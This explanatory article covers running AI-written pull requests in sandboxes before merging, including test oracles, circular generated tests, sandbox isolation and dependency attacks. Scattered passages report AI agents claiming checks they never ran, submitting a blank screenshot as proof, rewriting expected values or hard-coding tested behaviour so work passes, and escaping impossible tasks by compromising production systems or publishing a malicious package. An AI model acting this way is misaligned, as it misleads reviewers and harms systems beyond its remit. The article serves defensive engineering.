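# Running AI-written code in a sandbox before merging it: what the checks can and cannot establish

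## What it means to run a change before merging it

Pre-merge validation means building a proposed version of a program and running it in isolation before the change is merged into the version people use. Software teams have run automated tests at this point for decades. During 2026 several companies released systems that go further by having an AI agent start the whole application, decide what to try, click through it in a browser and send back screenshots and logs. Much of the demand for these systems exists because coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code on request, produce changes faster than people can check them.

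Most teams keep one shared copy of their code that nobody edits directly. To change it, someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes with a title and a description. Colleagues and automated systems check the pull request before anyone merges it into the shared copy. Every pull request involves two versions of the program, the base version (the code before the change) and the head version (the code with the change applied). Reviewers usually look at the diff, which shows the lines that differ between the two.

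The usual automated check is continuous integration, or CI. Whenever a pull request arrives, a CI server fetches the code, runs the project's tests and posts beside the pull request whether they passed. A test is a short program that runs part of the project's code on a chosen input and compares the result with a value someone wrote down in advance. Adobe's developer documentation page *Pull request tests* describes a typical setup in which Adobe's servers run every required test on each pull request. One of those tests compares the changed code with the main code, lists differences such as a removed class, and grades each as major, minor or patch. Adobe accepts only patch-level changes.

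CI is good at catching regressions, meaning behaviour that worked in the base version and fails in the head version, if an existing test covers it. A new feature has no existing tests, and whoever adds the feature normally adds tests for it in the same pull request.

Suppose a small online shop counts money in whole cents. Shipping costs 1,000 cents and is free when the goods in the cart reach 10,000, so a customer with 4,000 cents of goods pays 5,000, a customer with 9,999 pays 10,999, and a customer with exactly 10,000 pays 10,000. The person who runs the shop asks a coding agent: "Add coupon codes at checkout. SAVE10 takes 10% off the order." The AI writes every line, but this person is the author of the change in the sense that they asked for it and are responsible for it. The agent edits the checkout, writes some tests and opens a pull request. All the tests pass, and the author now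 has to decide whether to merge it.

### Why AI-written code raises the stakes

One small change like this is easy enough to read, but reviewers receive a great many of them. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, writes that developers can generate code far faster than their teams can review it, and that the queue of open pull requests has become the new constraint. Anthropic's Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, went into beta that same week in November. Abnormal AI's *Make Every PR Prove Itself* reports that coding agents at one cybersecurity company open more than 200 pull requests a day. Its engineers learn little from passing tests, because the tests can all pass without anything in the pull request showing that the change works against a real service. A reviewer who wants to see that has to copy the code to a laptop and run it there.

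The problem is worse for open-source projects, where strangers can submit changes. CodeRabbit (2026), a company that sells AI code review, argued in August that AI has shifted the bottleneck of software development from producing code to judging it. The company profits if readers believe this, but some of its examples don't depend on trusting it. GitHub, the site that hosts many of these projects, now lets maintainers limit incoming pull requests or turn them off. The curl project closed its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards reports of security flaws, after a year in which fewer than one report in twenty proved real.

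Volume matters more because the tests that come with a change often don't check it independently. A coding agent may write the new code, its tests and its description in one session, from one reading of the request. Suppose a supplier writes 03/04 for the fourth of March, and an agent importing the supplier's delivery dates reads it as the third of April. The agent writes an importer that returns April and a test that expects April, and it describes the imported dates as correct. The test passes in CI because it contains the same mistake as the code. Human programmers make such mistakes too, but a second person who reads the tests brings their own understanding of the request.

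An agent's decision that it has finished is weak evidence that it has solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 agent runs across 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in all its trials, but an outside check found the task solved in only 44% of them.

### From reading a change to running it

Code review began as reading. *Building TREX* (Mehrotra, 2026) traces it to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan on inspection at IBM, where developers printed out a program and went through it together line by line. Mehrotra, an engineer at Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, argues that most AI reviewers still only read. Some faults can't be found by reading because they exist only while the program is running. For example, a page may break after it has loaded, or an error may appear only after a particular sequence of steps.

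A validator is an automated system, usually a program plus an AI agent, that runs the change and reports on it. Most of its components are old. Many CI systems already build the application, and some also operate a browser, following scripts that people wrote earlier. Newer validators add an agent that looks at the particular change, chooses scenarios for it, writes whatever tests they need, carries out the scenarios and reports the evidence.

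Greptile arrived at its current validator after two designs failed. It first built TREX, short for "Test, Run, Execute", as a standalone agent that wrote and ran tests, hoping that this would also uncover bugs, but it didn't. The tests had little to do with what the user was trying to do and missed edge cases, and the agent kept exploring code that Greptile's ordinary reviewer had already explored. Mehrotra concluded that generating tests and finding bugs are separate activities. Greptile then tried using a single agent for everything, but starting services, taking screenshots and running tests overloaded it. In the design Mehrotra described in June 2026, the reviewer agent reads the diff, picks out issues to investigate and starts a TREX agent for each, in parallel. Each TREX agent receives what the reviewer has found so far and works only on its assigned issue.

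CodeRabbit Verify, which entered public beta on 18 November 2026, focuses more on testing in the browser. It runs user journeys, which are sequences of actions such as finding a product, putting it in the cart and paying. AI in Testing Daily's *Runtime Harness Governance in QA* (2026) outlines the design: an isolated sandbox for the pull request is set up with the software the project needs and with databases or programs that imitate them, and the journeys then run against a live build of the application. The DevOps Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is lighter and runs a few short journeys to confirm that the software builds, runs and passes basic checks.

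### One run from start to finish

To test the coupon change with Verify, somebody writes `@coderabbitai verify` in a comment on the pull request. According to CodeRabbit's *review commands* documentation page, the tool treats any text after "verify" as instructions on what to test. If the command is posted as a reply within a review thread, CodeRabbit accepts it but doesn't start a test run.

The validator then has to decide what to try. TREX's reviewer agent would read the coupon diff and might send one agent to try a misspelled code and another to test whether checkout still works without one. Opslane, a smaller vendor, says its tool uses the pull request description to determine what the change should do, then searches the code for places where that could go wrong, such as when two requests arrive at once or a user has fewer permissions.

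Deciding what to try is easier than deciding what should happen. Testers call the standard for judging whether a result is right an oracle, and vendors take their oracles from different places. Opslane takes its oracle from the description, which the coding agent itself wrote for the coupon change. AI in Testing Daily reports that Verify bases its scenarios on the repository's documentation and existing tests, so that new code is not the standard for its own correctness. VibeTested's *CodeRabbit* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI tools, says Verify draws on the pull request's commits, code, tests and documentation. The two accounts are consistent if Verify uses the new code to decide where to look and the older material to decide what to expect. That arrangement should help most with behaviour the shop already had, because the shop's older documentation and tests predate coupons and so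 cannot mention SAVE10.

The next step is the sandbox, an isolated, disposable environment where code can run without reaching the host machine, secrets or live systems. The validator copies the head version into it and installs the dependencies, the outside software that the project needs to run. The run also needs a database with some products in it. A checkout normally contacts a payment company, so to avoid charging a real card, the validator replaces the company with a mock, which returns prepared answers such as "payment accepted".

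Vendors and companies build these environments differently. Opslane makes a fresh copy of the customer's application for each pull request, with test data and test email inboxes, and deletes it after the run. Abnormal AI, which built its own system, found full copies too expensive at a few hundred runs a day. Its agents share one running copy of the company's platform, and each agent replaces only the service it has changed and gets private copies of the databases that service uses. Over about 250 recent runs, the median time from request to running services was 112 seconds, while deploying one service through the company's full CI pipeline can take 20 to 30 minutes. The shorter wait makes it practical for a coding agent to run its work, read the failure, fix it and run it again before anyone looks at it.

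Once the application is running, an AI agent called a browser agent tests it through its interface by clicking, typing and reading the page. It opens the shop, fills a cart, enters SAVE10 and reads the total. Other checks may send requests directly to the server. If the feature is behind a login or a switch that hides it from most users, the agent also has to log in or set the switch. Mehrotra describes TREX agents that set up the environment, log in, set the switch correctly and return a screenshot of the feature.

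The agent's own summary of the run is not enough. TREX at first returned a list of bullet points, and Greptile found that the agent sometimes listed checks it had never run. When a bullet point reported a failure at checkout, the reader also had to guess whether the fault was in the setup, the shop or the test itself. TREX now attaches screenshots, logs, records of requests and responses, and the scripts it ran, as well as a video for an animation.

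This kind of evidence can also mislead if nobody looks at it. One agent at Abnormal AI uploaded a screenshot of a blank page as proof that its change worked. The server had returned a success code and the page had the right title, but the content had never appeared. The company's screenshot tool now reports the fraction of pixels that differ from the most common colour and the text that appeared on the page.

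A validator needs more verdicts than pass and fail, because tests can run without touching the change, for example when the coupon field is switched off in the sandbox. QA.tech's *Unverified PR verdict, PR detail context, and device-preset autofill* (2026) announced a separate "unverified" result for this case, which is reported with the obstacle and does not block the merge. Verify likewise reports failures to start the application separately from faults in its behaviour, since the coupon field can't be tested if the sandbox never starts. CodeRabbit applies the same logic in Runtime Verification, a different feature that tests suspected security holes. Releasebot's *CodeRabbit Release Notes* (2026) reprints the company's explanation, which uses the example of one user trying to fetch another user's document. A refusal from the server shows that the document is protected only if the request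 reached the ownership check. If the server refused because the test user had not logged in, the result should be "inconclusive".

The report then goes back to the pull request or to a coding agent. Verify exports its findings as text an agent can use, and the user can send a failed journey to CodeRabbit's agent or another one for repair.

It is unclear how much all this improves on ordinary CI, because the descriptions of TREX and Verify come directly or indirectly from the companies that sell them. AI in Testing Daily advises treating CodeRabbit's claims about reduced manual testing as unverified, and VibeTested listed Verify on launch day without having tried it. Greptile's account deserves somewhat more trust where it describes the company's own failures, such as an agent that made false claims about its tests, because a company has little reason to invent them.

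### Three questions about a clean run

If the run on the coupon change finishes and the validator reports no problems, what the author has learned depends on what the run was able to test.

A change runs if the shop's software builds, starts and takes a customer through checkout without crashing. A sandbox test can show this for the customer journeys it covers, even if nobody knows in advance what the total should be. The test is useful because a change that breaks checkout altogether will cost the shop money within minutes, but it doesn't show whether the amounts are right.

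Running a change can show whether it meets a stated condition only if someone has stated one. The condition may be the expected value in a test, a sentence in the documentation, or a contract, which sets out what code must do for its callers, such as the type, range or format of what it returns. This kind of check can give a firm answer, as an example from Abnormal AI shows. An agent had to add two pieces of information to the replies of an internal service: the time at which the system had evaluated a message, and the delay since it was sent. The values had to match the stored data exactly, the delay had to be right even when it was zero, and results spread over several pages had to stay complete. The agent started the real service with a real database and inserted four rows with times it had chosen, so it could work out the right answers beforehand. When it requested the rows a page at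 a time, every value matched and each row came back exactly once.

A pass on a stated condition is only as good as the check behind it. Jarmak separates two questions: whether the checking system ran properly on the intended version of the code, and whether it can distinguish acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. A validator can succeed at one and fail at the other, for example by correctly running a weak test.

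Intent is what the author wanted the change to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A validator can compare the shop's behaviour only with the written part, and maintainers do reject changes that pass every test. Abnormal AI deals with this partly by having its engineers settle the design in a planning stage, before any code exists. The plan lists the evidence that the coding agent must later produce. It also has a place for manual checks on matters that need human judgement, each with a note on why running the software would not be enough.

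The person who requested the coupon change wrote no such plan. The request is eleven words long, and the existing code determines how the shop counts money and charges for shipping. The coding agent had to guess what else the person expects of a coupon.

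## Where the expected result comes from

Suppose a validator puts 8,000 cents of goods in the cart, enters SAVE10 and reads a total of 8,100 cents. Nothing in the run shows whether 8,100 is right, so the validator needs an oracle, a source for the expected result that is outside the program. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage reprinted by the software testing blog DevelopSense, he listed examples including tables, values calculated by hand and informal descriptions of what the program should do.

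Finding a trustworthy oracle is often harder than running the program, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, allows for oracles that give no answer for some tests, and measures all oracles against a hypothetical one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general a real oracle can't be both. An unsound oracle lets faults through to the merge, while an incomplete one raises false alarms, which waste time and may lead a coding agent to "repair" correct code.

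### What each kind of oracle can judge

Crashes and error messages are the easiest oracle to obtain, because recognising them takes no knowledge of how coupons should work. If the server returns an error whenever a customer enters SAVE10, the change is broken whatever discount the author intended. But a checkout that charges the customer nothing would pass this oracle. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) note in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* that automatic test generators can find only crashes and memory errors unless somebody states the expected behaviour.

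The base version supplies expected results for everything the change should leave alone. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) describe this as the regression oracle, under which a change should preserve the previous version's behaviour. The base shop charges 9,000 cents for 8,000 cents of goods without a coupon, so the head version should too. But the base shop has no coupons, so it can't supply an expected total for SAVE10. Expected results taken from the base version are also wrong wherever that version has a bug.

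Existing tests record some of the same behaviour as the base version. They add information if a person took the expected value from a requirement, but very little if someone copied it from the program's output. The test file rarely shows which happened. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles. They group existing tests with the current code because the reviewed systems use the tests as a record of what the code does, and so inherit any fault in the tests.

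The expected result for new behaviour can come from a written specification or the project's documentation, if either covers that behaviour. Suppose the shop's documentation requires every total to be a whole number of cents. A customer with 3,333 cents of goods owes 4,333 with shipping, and taking 10% off gives 3,899.7. That total breaks the rule, but both 3,899 and 3,900 satisfy it. A test may also be stricter than its specification. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, uses sorting as its example. The specification requires the items to come out in order with none lost, so a test that also fixes the order of two equal items can reject a correct program.

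The request is the only text written before the new code that mentions SAVE10. It rules out a total of 9,000 cents, which would mean no discount, but it leaves unclear whether "the order" includes shipping. Models can turn a clear request into usable expectations. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote checks for 10 real bugs in a Java library from plain-language requirements, without seeing the code. Their checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement after comparing the buggy code with its fix, so the models' instructions were far more precise than the coupon request.

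The last resort before asking a person is an AI's own judgement. A browser agent may look at the checkout page and decide that the total seems reasonable. This is often the only oracle available when nobody wrote down the expected behaviour, such as whether a misspelled code should produce an error message. In 17 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle rested mainly on what the model had learned in training, and they warn that such an oracle can be wrong without any sign of it. They add that the label "LLM as a judge" describes how a system reached a verdict but is no reason to trust the verdict. The same model could compare the total with a documented rule or with its general impression of online shops. They recommend asking what someone would cite to defend the verdict if it were disputed.

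When Konstantinou and colleagues tested four models on judging whether given expectations were correct, accuracy fell below 50% in some settings. Those models are long out of date and current ones are better at detecting ordinary mistakes, but even a better model cannot determine whether this shopkeeper meant to discount the shipping.

### Why tests copied from the code are circular

The coding agent's own tests might include one that puts 8,000 cents of goods in the cart, adds 1,000 cents of shipping, applies SAVE10 and expects a total of 8,100. The agent may have worked out 8,100 from the request, or it may have run its new code and pasted in the answer. In the second case, the test compares the code with its own earlier output, so it passes whether the author wanted 10% off everything or off the goods alone, which would make the right total 8,200.

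*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gives definitions that make the problem precise. A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program produce a different result from a correct one. It detects the fault only if it also flags that result as wrong:

detected = triggered and (actual output ≠ expected output)

If 8,200 is the right total, the program is wrong to return 8,100. The copied test triggers this fault but can't detect it, because the test's expected output is also 8,100.

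In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens, using 145 merged pull requests from three widely used Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They treated the merged code as correct and introduced 60,780 small artificial faults, called mutants, in or near the functions that each pull request had changed. A mutant might replace a plus sign with a minus sign or alter a constant.

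The projects' existing tests caught 58.6% of the mutants they could check in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. The researchers discarded the caught mutants, assuming that a team would not merge a change that fails its tests. Some of the remaining mutants did not change the program's behaviour, so the researchers kept a mutant only if a model could write a test that distinguished it from the correct code within eight attempts.

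For each remaining fault, the researchers gave the model Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the diff between them. The model never saw the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines, ran it, and had up to six turns to revise it until the test passed on the faulty code. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct version and sorted the results into four classes.

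| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Of the generated tests, 8–17% required the faulty behavior and 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised an error.

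Part of the imbalance comes from how such tools choose which tests to keep. They accept a test only if it passes on the current code, but a test that reveals a fault in that code has to fail, so the tools rewrite or discard it. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap". Tests that must pass on the current version can protect it against later changes, but they can't find the bugs already in it. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei's team kept tests that were still failing when the model ran out of turns.

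The team then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests and their faults through as many as 49 later pull requests. By the end, 83–91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others were no longer counted because someone had rewritten the code containing the fault. These tests do harm even after a developer finds the bug, because they fail when the developer fixes it and make the fix look like a regression.

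These percentages describe artificial mutants, and a coding agent's real mistakes may differ. For example, misreading a request is a larger error than swapping an operator. The figures also cover only faults that the existing tests had missed and that a model could detect. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might recognise more of the faults, but a tool that keeps only passing tests would still discard the tests that exposed them.

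### What a fail-to-pass check proves

A test can pass on the new code even if it is unrelated to the change. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) says that, to avoid this, the test should fail if you undo the implementation. A test that fails on the base version and passes on the head version is called a fail-to-pass test.

Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026), in *ADAPT*, built a system that has an AI agent write such tests for a pull request. It works as follows:

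1. The agent reads the diff and the changed files in a workspace that holds the head version. To prevent copying, the researchers remove the project's history and leave out the tests that its developers wrote for this pull request. The agent writes its tests in new files and may not edit existing ones.
2. A checking tool copies the new tests into a second workspace, which has the full history.
3. The tool installs the head version and runs the tests. If none passes, it tells the agent to fix that first.
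4. The tool switches to the base version and runs the same tests. If none of the tests that passed on the head version fails here, it tells the agent to make them more specific to the change.
5. If at least one test fails on the base version and passes on the head version, the tool reports success. It also lists any changed lines that the successful tests didn't execute, so that the agent can extend them.

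One pull request corrected how SymPy, a Python library for algebra, compares the number 0.0 with other values. The agent's first test did not run properly on the head version. After several repairs it passed there, but it also passed on the base version. The agent then rewrote the assertion to target the new comparison rule, and the test failed on the base version as it should.

With GPT-5-mini, ADAPT produced at least one fail-to-pass test for 383 of 426 pull requests, or 89.9%. It ran out of time on 39 of the other 43. With the older GPT-4o it succeeded on 62.0%, while an earlier tool called BLAST succeeded on 35.4% with the same model. Four reviewers scored a sample of 70 tests from the GPT-5-mini runs on whether they checked behaviour that mattered to the change, and the average was 4.54 out of 5.

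This is good evidence that the tests detect the change, but it doesn't show that the change is right. ADAPT takes the new implementation as the specification, and Haratian and colleagues state that the check measures "change sensitivity, not PR correctness". This assumption did little harm in their experiment because the 426 pull requests were real bug fixes from a benchmark whose curators had checked each one by hand, whereas nobody has yet checked an AI-written change that is waiting for review.

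On the coupon change, the test that expects 8,100 cents would count as a success because it fails on the base version, where coupons don't exist, and passes on the head version. Now suppose the author wanted 8,200 and the testing agent writes a test that expects 8,200. The test fails on the head version, so the tool prompts the agent to make it pass. The agent rereads the code, finds that it returns 8,100, and changes the expected value to match, which removes the only test that would have caught the mistake.

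The check is also easier to satisfy with a new feature than with a bug fix. In ADAPT, a test may fail on the base version only because that version lacks a function. Any test that uses the coupon feature will fail there, even if it checks only that the checkout accepts a code and not that the total is correct. For a bug fix such as SymPy's, both versions can make the comparison, so a test must detect the wrong answer to fail on the base version.

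Even when the head version is right, a test that has only run against that version may reject other correct ones. For example, it might require the exact message "Coupon applied" and fail a correct version that words it differently. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations of generated tests for overlooking this problem.

A team can still use fail-to-pass checks if the expected value comes from somewhere other than the new code. The check shows that the test is sensitive to the change, and the value's source gives a reason to believe the result is right. The tool Testora, for example, compares a change's behaviour with the stated purpose of the pull request.

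### Writing the expected results first

The simplest way to keep expected results separate from the new code is to write them down before reading it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models solve small programming tasks, kept some of the wrong solutions and asked the same models to write tests. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same session as the faulty code.

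Giving the five models the description as well as the code raised detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points over giving them the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing the tests didn't close the gap. Konstantinou and colleagues found that neither the number of tests nor the share of code they executed explained the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults but still detected more of them, which suggests their expected values were better. The tasks were much smaller than a shop's checkout, and even the better method missed three faults in four.

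Some developers instead ask the model for tests in the same session as the code. One quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* says the model almost always finds problems while writing them. This is compatible with the experiment, in which tests written after the code still caught about one fault in seven. A coding agent may as well write tests while it works, as long as nobody counts them as an independent check.

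A second agent can provide that check, but only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that the second agent can absorb a misunderstanding from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. A pull request description that the first agent wrote carries the same risk. Two agents built on the same model may also misread a request in the same way, even in separate sessions, and the paper leaves open whether the second agent needs a different model.

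Expected results written in advance can be wrong too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on sets of tests that four recent models wrote from a specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30–56% of these sets accepted a correct implementation written by a person. They rejected 13–84% of the wrong implementations, but those figures are rough because they come from 7 to 20 projects per model. A failed check is therefore a reason to examine the expected result as well as the code, which is much easier if the list records where each result came from.

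For the coupon change, the author or a separate agent could write this list from the request, the documentation and the base version:

| Goods in cart | Code entered | Expected total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | None | 5,000 | Base version |
| 10,000 | None | 10,000 | Base version |
| 8,000 | SAVE10 | Less than 9,000 | The request |
| 8,000 | SAVE10 | 8,100 or 8,200 | Not stated, so ask the author |
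| 8,000 | SAVE99, which doesn't exist | 9,000 and an error message | An AI's judgement, for the author to confirm |

Someone can write the list without knowing how the coding agent built the feature. Once the code exists, they can turn each row into a test or give it to a browser agent, as long as they don't change the expected totals. A head version that charges 8,100 satisfies the first three rows if it handles ordinary carts correctly, and the fourth remains a question for the author. The coding agent's test would have put 8,100 in the fourth row without a source, and nobody would have raised the question.

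A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass can change the expected value instead of the code. The finished checks should therefore be somewhere the agent can't edit them, such as a separate repository. The validator can then copy them into the sandbox at the start of each run, replacing any altered versions in the pull request.

Protecting the files isn't always enough if the agent can run the checks while it works. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to build a software library. Agents that could use the tests as they worked passed them by writing the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library itself unused or missing. Agents without the tests built less of the library than requested. A reasonable compromise is to give the coding agent the requirements in words, including the author's answer about shipping,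 and reserve at least some of the carts and totals for the validator to try afterwards.

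## Building the sandbox and installing the dependencies

Before the validator can test the shop's checkout, it has to set up the sandbox and install the shop's packages. Most of the unfamiliar code in a run arrives at this stage, because even a small web shop may depend on hundreds of packages written by strangers. Mistakes here also affect every later result. For example, a correct checkout total proves little if the payment library is a fake that the validator's agent wrote.

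### What a sandbox shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, whenever they open a file, ask for memory or connect to a network. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles those requests.

A container, the kind of sandbox that Docker creates, is a group of ordinary processes on the host machine. The host's kernel gives them their own view of the files, processes and network, and limits how much memory and processor time they can use. Code in the container still makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel can give the code control of the whole machine, including every other container on it.

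gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a layer in between. It is a program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, and it makes only a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel. The interception slows down work that needs many system calls, such as unpacking thousands of small package files. gVisor also doesn't support everything that Linux does, so a program occasionally fails there although it would run on an ordinary server. A validator could mistake such a failure for a bug in the change.

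Firecracker, AWS's open-source tool, runs small virtual machines that start in a fraction of a second. Each has its own Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Firecracker simulates only a few devices, mainly a disk and a network card, which leaves little code for an attacker to exploit.

| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | What the code must defeat to take over the host | Main cost |
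|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel | Weakest isolation |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's, which makes limited calls to the host's | gVisor, and usually the host's kernel too | Slower system calls, some programs incompatible |
| Firecracker virtual machine | Its own | The virtualisation layer | Needs a host with hardware virtualisation |

A container may be enough for a company that checks its own employees' pull requests on a machine it deletes afterwards. A service that runs strangers' code on machines shared by many customers has a much stronger reason to use virtual machines.

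The sandbox must also confine the validator's agent. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) mentions a reported case in which agents were given tasks that their configuration made impossible. Instead of reporting the problem, they looked for workarounds and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models.

### Starting fresh, without secrets

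Even the strongest isolation doesn't help if the sandbox contains anything worth stealing or left over from the previous run. Suppose Tuesday's run installed a library for reading coupon codes. On Wednesday, a change that uses the library without declaring it as a dependency would pass in the same sandbox and then crash on the real server.

Failed installations also leave damage behind. Much of the evidence on this comes from research on setup agents, AI agents that work out how to install and run an unfamiliar project. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *SETUPX* that a failed installation can create package conflicts that a simple undo doesn't remove. Their agent, SetupX, saves copies of the container as it works and can return to any of them. An older agent, Repo2Run, goes back one step whenever a command fails.

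Restoring a saved copy still doesn't prove that anyone could rebuild the environment from scratch. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) asked several agents to set up 200 Python projects and record the steps as a recipe, then rebuilt each environment from its recipe in a fresh container. The rebuild itself failed for 33 of Repo2Run's recipes and 22 of Claude Code's, but for only one from the paper's own agent, Graph2Env. Claude Code accepted a setup once it worked in the container it had been modifying, whereas Graph2Env replayed its recipe from a clean start before accepting it.

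Replaying takes time because it repeats the whole installation. Sixteen of Graph2Env's 38 failed runs hit the time or step limit, mostly on projects with large packages. Teams can reduce this time by saving a clean image, a snapshot taken just after installation, and starting each run from a copy of it. They need to build a new image whenever the list of packages changes.

The sandbox should hold no live credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that work on real systems, because one leak can lead to others. According to Desimone, who works at the security company Elastic, attackers put a credential stealer into Trivy, a security scanner that many teams run in CI. The stealer collected secrets from build systems that ran Trivy, including the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a popular Python package for calling AI models. On 24 March 2026, the attackers used those credentials to publish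 malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole more credentials from whoever installed them.

The shop's sandbox can use a database password that works only there, and it doesn't need the real payment key. Cloud machines often have an internal address from which any program can request a token for the company's cloud account, so the sandbox's network rules have to block that address even if all secret files have been removed.

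### Which network addresses to allow

Installation normally needs a package registry, the server an installer downloads packages from. After that, most checks on the coupon change need no outside connection, because the shop, its database and the browser all run in the sandbox. A validator can therefore allow access to the registry during installation and block outside connections before it runs any tests. In his later experiments, Matter similarly gave agents internet access while they set up a project, but ran the final tests in a fresh container with no network.

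An approved address can still be a risk if the sandbox can send data to it. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python, during one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Within an hour, the package had run on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. A validator that only needs to download packages can use a read-only copy of the registry, which prevents publishing.

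### Installing the right packages

A project usually lists the packages it uses directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. Those packages need others, and the installer chooses versions for all of them, which may differ from one day to the next. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including the indirect ones. If the validator installs from the lock file, a new failure at checkout is less likely to come from a changed package version.

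Setup agents sometimes abandon the lock file when installing from it fails. Zhou and colleagues describe Repo2Run's attempt to install FHEMPY, a Python extension for smart-home software. The locked installation failed because of a conflict. Repo2Run tried similar commands several times, then installed packages with another tool that ignored the lock file. The installed versions differed from the recorded ones, which caused further errors. Even if the attempt had succeeded, the tests would have run against a different set of packages than the project specifies.

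A lock file can also contain a hash for each package file, which is a fingerprint computed from that file's contents. With the `--require-hashes` option, Python's installer, pip, refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. This protects the team if someone replaces a file after its hash was recorded, but not if the file was already malicious. A coding agent that adds a package or updates the lock file has decided whose code to trust, and the validator should point this out to the author even when all the tests pass.

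Some packages run code during installation. Many JavaScript packages have install scripts, and a Python package distributed as source code may run a build program. PyPI (2026) reports that malware in the LiteLLM and telnyx packages ran on installation and sent credentials to a remote server. Installers often have options to skip install scripts or accept only prebuilt packages. These options reduce the risk, but some packages won't work without their scripts, and malicious code in a package can instead run later, when a program starts.

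A coding agent may also try to import a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible name, such as `shop-coupon-utils`. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has noticed that models tend to invent this name and has registered it, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Even when a package is real, an agent may have to guess its name, because the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. Python code that contains `import docx` usually needs a package called `python-docx`. In one of the projects Pan and colleagues examined, Repo2Run overlooked the project's own list of packages and installed a different package called `docx`. That mistake only broke the setup, but a similar guess could have installed malware. A validator can avoid the problem by installing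 only what the lock file contains and asking a person to approve new names.

The threat is growing, judging by the number of published warnings, though some of the rise may come from better detection. Cisco Talos, a security research group, cites GitHub data for 2025 that show malware advisories rising 69% in a year. Python packages accounted for 17% of all advisories GitHub had reviewed, including those for ordinary security flaws.

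### The theft that tests didn't notice

On 17 November 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of `agent-framework` to PyPI. The package is Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents, and people download it about 41,000 times a week. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, describes how the attack worked.

The first malicious version, 1.26.1, appeared at 20:35 UTC. According to Cornelißen (2026), *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, PyPI quarantined 1.26.1 at 21:06, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, and PyPI quarantined that version at 21:16. Nobody has published how many people installed either version.

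Each version placed a small file ending in `.pth` among the installed Python packages. Python processes these files every time it starts, and this one started a credential stealer. Once `agent-framework` was installed, starting any Python program, including the test runner, triggered the theft, even if the project never used the package.

The stealer searched environment variables, the settings that programs receive when they start, for names containing words such as TOKEN, SECRET or PASSWORD. It also read the settings of up to 300 other running processes, copied up to 60 credential files and requested access tokens for Microsoft's cloud, Azure. It bundled everything into a single web request. Version 1.26.2 used different file names, so a search for the first version's files would miss it. That version also targeted GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, which can give a job a short-lived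 identity token to exchange for cloud access, so an attacker could gain access even if the team stored no passwords.

The toolkit still worked because the malicious versions depended on the clean 1.26.0 release of `agent-framework-core`, a separate package that contains the toolkit's main code. AI in Testing Daily reports that applications using the toolkit continued to pass their tests. Every function returned the correct value, and ordinary tests don't check whether another process is reading the machine's passwords.

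If the coupon change had added such a package, the shop would still have charged the right totals throughout the run, and the validator would have reported no problems while the attacker received every secret in the sandbox.

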